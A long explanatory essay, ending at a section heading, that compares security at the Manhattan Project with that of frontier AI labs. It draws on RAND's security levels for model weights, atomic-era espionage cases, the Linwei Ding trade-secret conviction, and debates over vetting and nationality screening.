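# Government Weapons Programs and Private AI Labs: How Their Security Conditions Differ and What Past Espionage Can Predict

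## What is being compared, and what exposure means

A state weapons program is a government-directed effort to develop a secret weapon, in which contractors and universities often do the daily work. A frontier AI lab is a private company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models. Both hold secrets that foreign governments want. Historians know a good deal about how spies stole secrets from state weapons programs, especially the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War. Almost nothing is public about how often spies have stolen from AI labs, so people who worry about the theft of AI tend to use the atomic bomb project as a precedent. How far that precedent applies depends on how security differs between the two kinds of institution.

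### The Manhattan Project and the AI labs

The Manhattan Project was the American program, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. The project tested a plutonium device in New Mexico in July 1945, and the following month the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. It cost about $2 billion at the time. The workforce peaked at roughly 130,000 in mid-1944, most of them building and running factories. Turnover was high, so several times that many people worked on the project in total.

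Most of these people worked for private employers. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the chemical firm Union Carbide ran one uranium plant, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the camera company Kodak, ran another. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bombs. The Army owned the sites and set the security rules.

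That arrangement continued after the war, and the US Department of Energy still owns national laboratories that universities and firms operate. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, proposed the same model for AI. The government would own extremely secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and public-private partnerships would run them.

The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is a division of Google. They belong to shareholders and sell their products commercially, but they also have ties to the state. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, described OpenAI as reportedly recruiting from the CIA, and quoted the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. "Government" and "private" are therefore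 matters of degree. DuPont was a private company that worked under military orders at Hanford, whereas an AI lab with former intelligence officers on its security team still makes its own decisions.

### What each side has to protect

A weapons program has designs, materials and production methods to guard. A physicist can carry the design of the Nagasaki bomb in his head: a shell of explosives squeezes a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. Materials are much harder to steal. Soviet agents obtained a sample of uranium-235, but it weighed less than a milligram, and they could not realistically have smuggled out enough for a bomb. Production methods are harder to steal than a design but easier than materials. They fill thousands of pages, and Soviet intelligence collected about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949,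 copied the American plutonium design, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium before they could use that design.

An AI lab guards its model weights, its algorithmic secrets and its plans. Model weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and experimental results that make training cheaper or models better. Plans cover what the lab will train next, on what hardware, and when it will release the result.

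The standard study of how to protect model weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation with long ties to national security work. RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who takes them gets a finished model without paying for the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into it. The computing power alone cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

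The Manhattan Project had no equivalent to model weights, which are a finished product, as a bomb is, but also a single file that someone can copy without removing the original. The owner may never notice that the weights were copied.

Algorithmic secrets look much more like bomb designs. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the structure it has before training begins, is far smaller than the weights and can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Many more people also need to know it. Weights already ran to terabytes in 2024, too much for anyone to memorize. Defenders can slow their theft by limiting connection speeds. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. A spy who memorizes information and writes it down, as spies did at Los Alamos, could steal a lab's methods, but he would need a way to move the file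 to steal its weights.

### Exposure

Exposure here means the likelihood that a capable state will obtain a given secret within a given time, under the holder's present security. For example, a lab may have low exposure for its weights over the next month but high exposure for its training methods over the next three years.

The number of attempts matters as much as the strength of the defences. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation was to succeed with each method of attack, and noted that the combined chance rises when many operations are likely. If, for illustration, each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, a state that tried ten times would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. This is one reason well-defended institutions can still be badly exposed. RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security but still suffered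 severe breaches includes several US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear program, Google and Microsoft.

A secret's exposure is different from its value, though the two are easy to confuse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, addresses value when it puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that a rival state with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. Greater value adds to exposure by attracting more attempts at theft, but even an extremely valuable secret can be well protected.

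The harm a theft would do is also separate from exposure. The same agenda notes that a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and pass on an unrestricted version. That possibility is a reason to care about exposure, but it doesn't show how large the exposure is.

A secret also counts as exposed once it is stolen, whether or not the thief can use it. Soviet intelligence had the plutonium bomb design by the middle of 1945, so the exposure dates from then, even though the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949. With model weights, the delay could be much shorter. RAND lists only two other things a thief would need: the architecture, which might be inferred from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

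A lack of known thefts is weak evidence of low exposure. American and British investigators identified one of the two most important Soviet sources in the Manhattan Project only in 1949, years after he had handed over the bomb's design. In 2024, RAND counted at least one known leak, and arguably two, of AI models that were among the most capable of their time, but a public leak differs from a secret theft by a state. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

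### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the usual measure of a lab's defences. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights (from guessing passwords to armed break-ins), and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation. Each security level should stop the matching class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

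| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of the attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Skilled individuals; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through copy-resistant software; two independent layers of security |
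| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies able to run such operations more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets such a state cares about most | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for reaching SL5. It describes the SL5 attacker's effort as comparable to that of 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and decades of state infrastructure behind them. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and even the definition of SL5 requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to have the option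 of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The scale has weaknesses that matter for a comparison with weapons programs. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Placing insiders at SL3 can also mislead. That level fits a disgruntled employee who acts alone. But insiders who work for a foreign service, as the atomic spies did, have a state operation behind them, whether the service recruited them on the job or sent them to apply for it. By the scale's logic, they belong at SL4 or SL5.

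RAND also wrote its levels for weights and left architecture, training data and source code out of scope. A lab's rating on RAND's scale therefore covers its protection of weights, which have no counterpart in the atomic program, and gives little idea of how well it protects the secrets that most resemble a bomb design. Thiergart and colleagues do extend protection to research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model.

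### Where the labs stand in 2026

Published estimates put the leading labs at about SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, calls the security of frontier AI companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as placing both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security practices, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3.

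All accounts of the reviews, including Rosen's remarks, rest on a single newspaper story that Reuters could not verify. Anthropic also objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to any precise score, but it does much less to weaken the broader conclusion that the labs cannot reliably keep out a determined state, because Anthropic has conceded as much. Its own ASL-3 standard, the security tier it set for its more dangerous models, covered criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not novel attack chains, as the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) show. Faisal reports that an Anthropic risk report of August 2026 likewise put protection against sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown software flaws out of scope,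 and added that no frontier developer met that bar.

There is less evidence about Google DeepMind's security. Nevo wrote in 2025 that the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google's actual defences may well be stronger than that stated plan.

So it is uncertain whether a given lab is at SL3 or slightly below it, but this hardly matters here because the gap relevant to theft by states is between SL3 and SL4. There is good evidence that the labs are below SL4.

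### The differences, and the question

The security conditions of the two institutions differ in four main respects.

| | State weapons program | Frontier AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Government clearance before access to secrets | Open, international hiring with private background checks |
| Authority | Military or other government control, with secrecy laws behind it | Company management and employment contracts |
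| Places | Isolated, guarded sites | City offices and cloud data centres |
| Use | Secret, with no customers | On public sale, with new models every few months |

These are tendencies, and each has exceptions on both sides. The government conditions in the left-hand column do not guarantee security. The Manhattan Project had the Army, guarded sites and secrecy, but the Soviet Union still obtained the design of its most advanced bomb about two years after Los Alamos opened. RAND's benchmark for SL5, the top of the AI scale, nevertheless borrows from government practice by including protection equivalent to the US rules for the most restricted Top Secret information.

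Someone who knew only weapons precedents like that loss might forecast that a determined state would get a lab's core secrets in a similar time. These precedents understate the labs' exposure if labs are easier to steal from than the weapons record suggests, and overstate it if they are harder. A fair comparison requires equally determined attackers, the same length of time, and similar kinds of secrets. The answer may differ from one secret to another. A lab could lose its training methods faster than Los Alamos lost the bomb design and still keep its weights for longer.

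## Staff: security clearance and open hiring

Protecting a secret that a person can memorize starts with deciding who may have access to it. The US government calls this personnel vetting. According to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a federal guide, vetting covers the policies, processes and tools an agency uses to make and maintain a "trust determination". When the work involves classified information, the formal result is a security clearance.

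Vetting can test a person's past conduct, present loyalty, or openness to pressure and payment, and each needs different evidence. Police files and former employers can show what someone has done. Loyalty is harder to establish, because investigators must infer it from friends, politics and interviews, and it can change after they have finished. Investigators judge openness to pressure by looking for debts, secrets and relatives within reach of a foreign government. None of these is wrongdoing, so an honest person with a clean record may still be easy to blackmail.

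By RAND's count, security clearance in the United States now has up to six major steps, starting with a conditional job offer, a questionnaire and an initial screening. For the most sensitive posts, investigators also interview people who know the applicant, and checks continue after the person starts work. The Manhattan Project had little time to do most of this.

### Clearance in the Manhattan Project

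Every employee had to be cleared even before the Army joined the atomic bomb project. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history from the National Counterintelligence Center, traces this rule to June 1940, when early uranium research came under a federal defence committee that took its security regulations from the Army and Navy. After the Army took charge, it soon had tens of thousands of new people to clear.

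Most staff went through a routine check. If it turned up something worrying or too little information, counterintelligence agents investigated the person's background more thoroughly. They typically did this for scientists and technicians who had recently come from abroad, especially from Axis-controlled countries. Project leaders then weighed the risk against what the person could contribute. Trained scientists were scarce, so worrying findings did not always keep someone out. Groves recalled that clearance decisions had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

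Groves applied this most boldly to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he chose to direct Los Alamos. In February 1943 Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance. He had given money through Communist Party channels until the spring of 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. On 29 June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party" and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered the clearance in July anyway, calling Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project". He admitted four years later that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him. Pash had also proposed bodyguards who would keep watch on Oppenheimer, and counterintelligence agents accompanied him almost everywhere.

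The Americans checked the British scientists who joined them from late 1943 less thoroughly. Britain had cleared its own team, and Groves accepted those clearances. He was more careful with Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and his wife and family were stuck in occupied Poland. Groves let him in only after the head of the British mission intervened and Groves interviewed Rotblat in person.

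The Manhattan Project kept checking staff after they had started work. From 1943 it placed undercover agents in its offices, laboratories and plants, and surveillance squads disguised as hotel clerks, painters or gamblers followed suspects. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, a 36-volume official account that Groves commissioned in late 1944, includes a volume on intelligence and security. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* quotes that volume's totals of more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, most of them apparently careless talk, and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. The volume attributes people's secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

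They also thought they had succeeded, although two spies had separately given Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. According to a page of the volume that officials declassified late, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, prompt action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information".

The officers' confidence had some basis. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, American agents broke up Soviet spying at the Berkeley radiation laboratory in 1943 and uncovered more at Chicago in 1944. The leads came from investigating Communist Party members and Soviet agents, not from clearance files. At Los Alamos, the most secret site, project agents learned of the spying only after the war.

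### Five spies who got through

The best-known Soviet sources inside the project came in by different routes.

| Spy | Origin | Work | How he got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Germany | Theoretical physicist, Los Alamos | Member of the British mission |
| Theodore Hall | New York | Physicist, Los Alamos | Recruited from Harvard at 18 |
| David Greenglass | New York | Machinist, Los Alamos | Army posting |
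| George Koval | Iowa | Radiation safety, Oak Ridge and Dayton | Army posting |
| Oscar Seborer | New York | Electrical engineer, Los Alamos | Army posting |

The Fuchs case reflects worst on the vetters because British officials had the evidence and discounted it. *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, the National Archives' catalogue entry for a released file from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, describes him as an anti-Nazi agitator and Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. MI5 had heard this from the German consul in Bristol by 1934, but a Nazi official's word against a refugee carried little weight.

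In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted Fuchs for bomb research at Birmingham. According to Peierls's account in *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a blog history that draws on MI5 papers, officials first instructed him to tell Fuchs as little as possible, then granted full clearance, and Fuchs started in May. The Soviet Union still had its pact with Hitler then, and Germany did not invade until late June, so the wartime alliance cannot excuse the decision to clear him.

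Fuchs had offered himself to Soviet intelligence by 1942. His loyalty had been "certified by British Government security officials" when he met his courier, Harry Gold, in New York, according to *Crime of the Century* (2022), a reissue of an article by J. Edgar Hoover, the wartime FBI director. At Los Alamos he had access to practically everything. Time's *Worse Than Murder* reports that a congressional committee later judged him the most damaging spy in the history of nations. It also reports that his name was in a notebook among the papers of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and that for years nobody thought this significant. In November 1947 the new US Atomic Energy Commission cleared him again at British request, apparently without asking the FBI for even a name check.

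Fuchs spied out of Communist conviction. He later accepted Soviet money, but told his courier that he took it to prove his loyalty.

Even a perfect background check before Hall was hired would have found a teenager with left-wing politics and no act of disloyalty. He had been a Communist and a labour organiser as a student, but he had no contact with Soviet intelligence when he reached Los Alamos. He offered to spy for the Soviet Union during a visit to New York in the autumn of 1944, aged 19. He worked on the implosion experiments for the plutonium bomb and passed on what he learned about its design, along with material on uranium separation. He told his Soviet contact that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon and that, since other countries would have it anyway, the Soviet Union ought to keep up. His reasons were partly Communist, but someone who was not a Communist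 could have shared his judgment about the balance of power.

Greenglass, too, began spying after he was cleared. The Army drafted him and sent him to Los Alamos in August 1944. He and his wife had belonged to the Young Communist League, which a proper check of his politics could have found. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him that November through Greenglass's wife. Greenglass had a narrow job, helping to make moulds for the shaped explosives that squeezed the bomb's core. His sketches were much cruder than Fuchs's reports, but they helped Moscow check those reports because they came from a second source. He acted from belief and family loyalty, and a courier also paid him $500.

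Koval should have been the easiest of the five to catch. His family moved from Iowa to the Soviet Union in 1932, when he was 18. He took a chemistry degree in Moscow, and Soviet military intelligence trained him and sent him back to America in 1940. The US Army drafted him in 1943, gave him technical training and posted him to Oak Ridge, where his radiation safety work took him through much of the site. It then posted him to Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the plutonium bomb's trigger. The Army never established that he had spent about eight years in the Soviet Union. He was the only trained intelligence officer of the five, which makes it hard to separate conviction from duty in his motives.

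Seborer came from a family of Communists in New York. He worked at Los Alamos from late 1944 on the circuits that fired the plutonium bomb's detonators, and in the early 1950s he moved to the Soviet bloc. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him publicly only in 2019, and how much he handed over is still uncertain. As with the others, his politics were the warning sign and apparently also his motive.

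An investigator with enough time could have found Communist ties in all five cases, and a flat rule against such ties would have kept all five people out. It would also have kept out Oppenheimer, who, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, never joined the party, and an unknown number of other useful and loyal people. So the wartime failure came partly from failed investigation, as with Koval, and partly from a decision to accept risk in exchange for speed. AI labs are also in a hurry and short of talent, and face the same tradeoff.

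The five spies' cases offer much less evidence about bribery, since none of them seems to have spied mainly for money. Later American cases provide that evidence. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with a full modern clearance, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 to pay his debts, and he passed two polygraph tests while spying for them.

### Vetting at AI labs

Frontier labs publish little about how they vet their staff. According to Anthropic's privacy notice for applicants and employees, they must provide a government identification number so that the company can verify their identity and right to work. Every American employer has to make similar checks. These checks guard against impostors, such as the North Korean operatives who have taken remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities. But they would not have stopped Koval, who served under his own name and concealed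 only where he had lived.

The most detailed public plan is the draft SL5 Standard. Thiergart and colleagues thank security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing to it, but neither company has to follow it. The standard would assign every job at a lab one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job comes to the most dangerous models and the systems that protect them.

Staff at all five levels would fill in a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the form on which applicants for a US clearance list their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and much else. The private version would cover similar ground, and the company would check the answers against whatever sources a private firm can lawfully use. Staff at the two lowest levels would sign an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. At the third level they would also have to report foreign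 contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth they would give notice of travel, and the company would interview them and their referees. Staff at the fifth level, who have custody of the weights, would accept close monitoring and restrictions that last after they leave.

The company would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The government long reviewed Top Secret clearances every five years, but it has been replacing that cycle with continuous checks.

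However, more frequent screening does not make up for poorer sources. A company cannot search the files of the FBI or a foreign security service, the kind that contained the evidence against Fuchs. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies on a company's version mostly risks losing the job. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether a lab could reach SL5 without the government's help.

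Their answer in the meantime is to depend less on any one person. Sensitive operations on the weights would need two authorised people, at least one of them from the fifth level, and nobody could be alone in the rooms that house the protected network. These measures protect a file well but do much less for algorithmic secrets, which an engineer can remember, so a lab depends on vetting to protect those secrets about as heavily as Los Alamos did.

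### The limits that employment law sets

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports that an employer obtains from an outside firm. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. These rules are a sensible protection against false accusations for most jobs, but they could let a spy who applies for a job close to model weights read what the investigators know.

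Lyons (2026) argued in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* that the act in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, and asked Congress to override it. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies defend themselves against economic espionage, so he has an interest in more such checks. "Prevents" is also a little strong, because a lab can still commission the inquiry if it discloses it, and the candidate already knows most of what a foreign-influence check looks at, such as travel, business interests and relatives abroad. The act does most harm when the finding depends on a confidential source.

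*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, proposes getting around the problem by having government agencies keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation about access. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 includes help with vetting in the assistance that agencies may give AI companies. The Just Security article also suggests a narrower override than the one Lyons wants, limited to the act's procedures and to a defined set of sensitive jobs.

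The same article recommends matching the depth of vetting to the job. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with biological weapons or hacking, would also have their foreign ties reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a government clearance, with continuing checks on finances and foreign influence. This approach is similar to the SL5 draft's, but vetting most staff would cost less. It is again weak on algorithmic secrets, since many of the people who know them may never handle raw weights.

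### Linwei Ding

The clearest documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than two thousand pages, including designs for the sixth generation of Google's AI chip, as Lyons told the Senate. Most of the rest concerned the hardware and software that combine thousands of chips into one machine for training models. The charges did not involve model weights.

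Prosecutors said the main copying ran from May 2022 to the spring of 2023. Ding pasted material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method evaded the company's monitoring. While still employed by Google, he took part in one Chinese technology start-up and founded another. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China.

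Google did not detect an upload until December 2023. Ding told the company's investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had kept nothing. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing, and it searched its logs and found the earlier uploads.

About a year and a half passed between the first theft and the first suspicion, although the evidence was in Google's own logs throughout. Reading those logs more closely would have helped more than background checks or disclosure rules. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the start-ups came later. The SL5 draft's duty to report second jobs is aimed at this kind of conduct, but it depends on staff answering honestly.

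Lyons treats the case as the product of a Chinese state system that rewards theft, and notes that Ding openly presented the stolen designs to investors as his company's advantage. The verdict partly supports this. To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and they showed that Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. But nothing public suggests that an intelligence service trained or directed him. He was careless in ways that a trained agent would avoid and still went undetected for more than a year, which suggests that a careful insider might last longer.

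### Does nationality predict spying?

Ding is a Chinese citizen, and some US officials want to bar foreign staff from frontier models. Just Security reports that administration officials suggested this in 2026, but industry objections kept it out of an executive order. It also reports that a Commerce Department order that June briefly forced Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees' access to two models. Export law already treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A company may therefore need a licence to show such technology to one of its own Chinese engineers.

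A bar would hurt the labs badly. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a finding by MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures describe published researchers, not the staff of any particular lab, and the labs do not release their own figures. A Chinese degree also does not establish Chinese citizenship. But the labs recruit from this pool, and their research staff are probably more international than the American scientists at Los Alamos were.

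People who oppose judging staff by nationality can point to the atomic spies. Four of the five were born in the United States, while émigrés such as Hans Bethe, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller did central work on the bomb and are not known to have given the Soviet Union anything. The project's extra checks on scientists from Axis countries found no Axis spies, apparently because there were none, and the one émigré who did spy had come from Germany but worked for the Soviet Union.

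This argument is weaker than it looks, because most people on the project were American-born, so the useful comparison is between rates of spying. Nineteen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos and one of them, Fuchs, was a spy, a rate of about 5%. If the laboratory employed roughly 3,000 people, its three known American-born spies come to about 0.1%. By that estimate, a member of the British mission was about fifty times as likely to spy as an American. But without Fuchs the British rate would be zero, and counting the émigrés whom the Americans hired directly would lower the foreign rate a good deal. Five spies are too few to settle the question.

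The main argument for considering nationality is that a foreign government can coerce its citizens. Lyons told the Senate that Chinese citizens face imprisonment under a 2017 intelligence law if they refuse their government's requests, and that the state also pressures families and bans people from leaving the country. Someone whose parents live in Shanghai may be loyal to an American employer and still give in. The shortage of coerced atomic spies in the 1940s is poor evidence that coercion would be rare now, because the Soviet Union had a supply of willing Communists in America and seldom needed to threaten anyone.

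China also seems to recruit from a different pool than Moscow did in 1943, when the best predictor of spying was Communist politics, which people of many nationalities shared. Lyons describes talent programmes that offer bonuses of half a million dollars or more, along with laboratory space and national prestige. These offers appeal most to people who might want to build a career in China, and most of those people are Chinese. Nationality is therefore probably of some use in predicting who will spy for China, but it is probably a weak predictor for any particular person, because thousands of Chinese researchers work in American AI and few thefts are known.

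An employee's exposure to pressure through family depends on where the relatives live, whatever passport the employee holds. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai is as exposed as a Chinese citizen in the same position, and more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated. Koval was an American citizen by birth, but his wife and parents were in the Soviet Union. He would have passed a nationality rule but been caught by a question about where his family lived, if anyone had checked the answer. US arms-export rules already work partly in this way. They do not treat nationality alone as a bar to technical data, and in certain cases they let a company instead screen staff for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, meaning regular travel, business ties or continuing dealings with those countries' agents. Applications for Chinese nationals who need a licence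 still face a policy of denial.

Nationality is easier to check than family ties, so a lab with weak vetting has some reason to screen by nationality until it has a better test, but only for the handful of people who can move the weights. The lab can turn away good candidates for those few jobs without much harm. It has very little reason to screen research staff at large this way, because it would lose much of the talent that produces its secrets, and some of those people would take what they know to a competitor. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California who had worked on American missiles during the war, because it suspected him of Communist ties. It held him under restrictions for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missile programme.

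## Authority: military control and company powers

The US government shut Qian out of every secret project in the country and kept him from leaving for five years. A company could have dismissed him and perhaps sued him, but it would not have had those powers. The term "military control" loosely covers several such powers. Five matter most for keeping secrets, and AI labs have weaker versions of most of them.

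| Power | State weapons program | US company |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate and watch staff | Surveillance of private life; government files | Monitoring of company devices, accounts and offices; hired investigators |
| Restrict travel and speech | Military orders; secrecy duties that can last for life | Contract terms, which are hard to enforce after someone leaves |
| Punish | Prison, and for some wartime or nuclear spying, death | Dismissal, lawsuits, a request to prosecutors |
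| See classified threat intelligence | Direct access, though agencies often share late | Whatever agencies choose to tell cleared employees |
| Put secrecy ahead of revenue | No revenue to lose | Legal, but costly in sales and speed |

### The five powers in practice

During the war, the Army faced few limits on surveillance. Censors read the mail of Los Alamos residents, and agents followed Oppenheimer and tapped his phone. In peacetime the FBI usually needs a warrant, which in spying cases it can get from a secret court that Congress set up in 1978. A company can read nearly everything on its own laptops and networks if it warns its staff, but it commits a crime if it taps an employee's private phone. Federal law also forbids most private employers to demand lie-detector tests, though this matters little, since Ames passed two while spying. The limit on watching employees' private lives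 is more serious, because a company's logs won't show that an engineer explained a training method to someone over dinner.

Los Alamos residents could not tell relatives where they lived, and they needed permission for personal trips outside a small part of New Mexico. The Army had also wanted to commission the scientists as officers, but the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected, and the laboratory stayed civilian. Edward Condon, its associate director, resigned after about six weeks, largely over the security rules. The Army could therefore give orders to the soldiers, several of whom turned out to be spies, but it needed the consent of the scientists it most wanted.

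Government secrecy duties can also outlast the job. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained classified information. An AI lab has non-disclosure agreements, which help only once it notices a breach. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a researcher can move directly from one lab to a competitor. Trade secret law forbids her to use the first lab's methods there, but it is hard to prove that she used an idea from memory.

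The state can punish far more severely than a company can. The government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 under the Espionage Act, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the death penalty for some leaks of nuclear secrets. Yet the government never charged Theodore Hall. The main evidence against him came from decrypted Soviet cables, and officials did not want to reveal in court that they could read them. AI has no equivalent of the atomic secrecy law. A lab whose employee steals a method has to persuade prosecutors to treat the theft as a trade secret case, and prosecutors can then seek up to 15 years in prison for each count of economic espionage.

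The same cables gave investigators their decisive lead on Klaus Fuchs. Without them, his employers could have kept checking him for years and found little beyond his politics. An AI lab has no codebreakers reading a foreign intelligence service's messages, so it learns what that service is planning only if a government agency decides to tell it. This is probably the largest gap of the five, although in the atomic case the intelligence came too late to protect the bomb design.

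No law requires an AI lab to put revenue first, and directors have wide freedom to spend money on security. But sales and investors pay for computing power, and a lab that held back a model for a year to protect it would lose customers to labs that did not. General Leslie Groves had no customers to lose when he ran the Manhattan Project, but he was also under pressure to work quickly.

### Groves and Oppenheimer

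In July 1943, Groves ordered his security officers to clear Oppenheimer "irrespective of the information which you have". He could do this because the officers worked for him, and nobody whose only job was security could stop him. He was also responsible for delivering the bomb. In most companies, the head of security likewise reports to executives who are also responsible for the next product. Military control let one person quickly settle the conflict between secrecy and speed, but did not guarantee that he would choose secrecy.

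Groves's decision to clear Oppenheimer seems to have turned out well. Los Alamos tested a bomb two years later, and most historians think Oppenheimer gave the Soviet Union nothing. But Groves could not have known that in 1943. In August, weeks after the clearance, Oppenheimer told security officers that someone had approached scientists on behalf of the Soviet Union. He refused for months to name the intermediary, his friend Haakon Chevalier, and did so only when Groves ordered him to in December.

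Groves's decision to hire Oppenheimer, a brilliant researcher with worrying contacts, was less risky for the Army than a similar hire would be for a company, because the Army could keep watching him. An AI lab could monitor such a researcher's work account and limit what he saw, but it could not follow him home or listen to his calls. If labs make similar hires, as they probably do in a race for talent, they have less protection than the Army had.

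The state later used its authority against Oppenheimer. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb program, held a four-week hearing and revoked his clearance, although its own hearing board had found him loyal. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the rules then in force. Oppenheimer had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, had a long-standing grudge against him. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the process had been unfair. The Soviet Union had obtained the wartime bomb design in 1945, so the revocation did little to keep it secret, and the government lost Oppenheimer's advice.

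### The Rudman report

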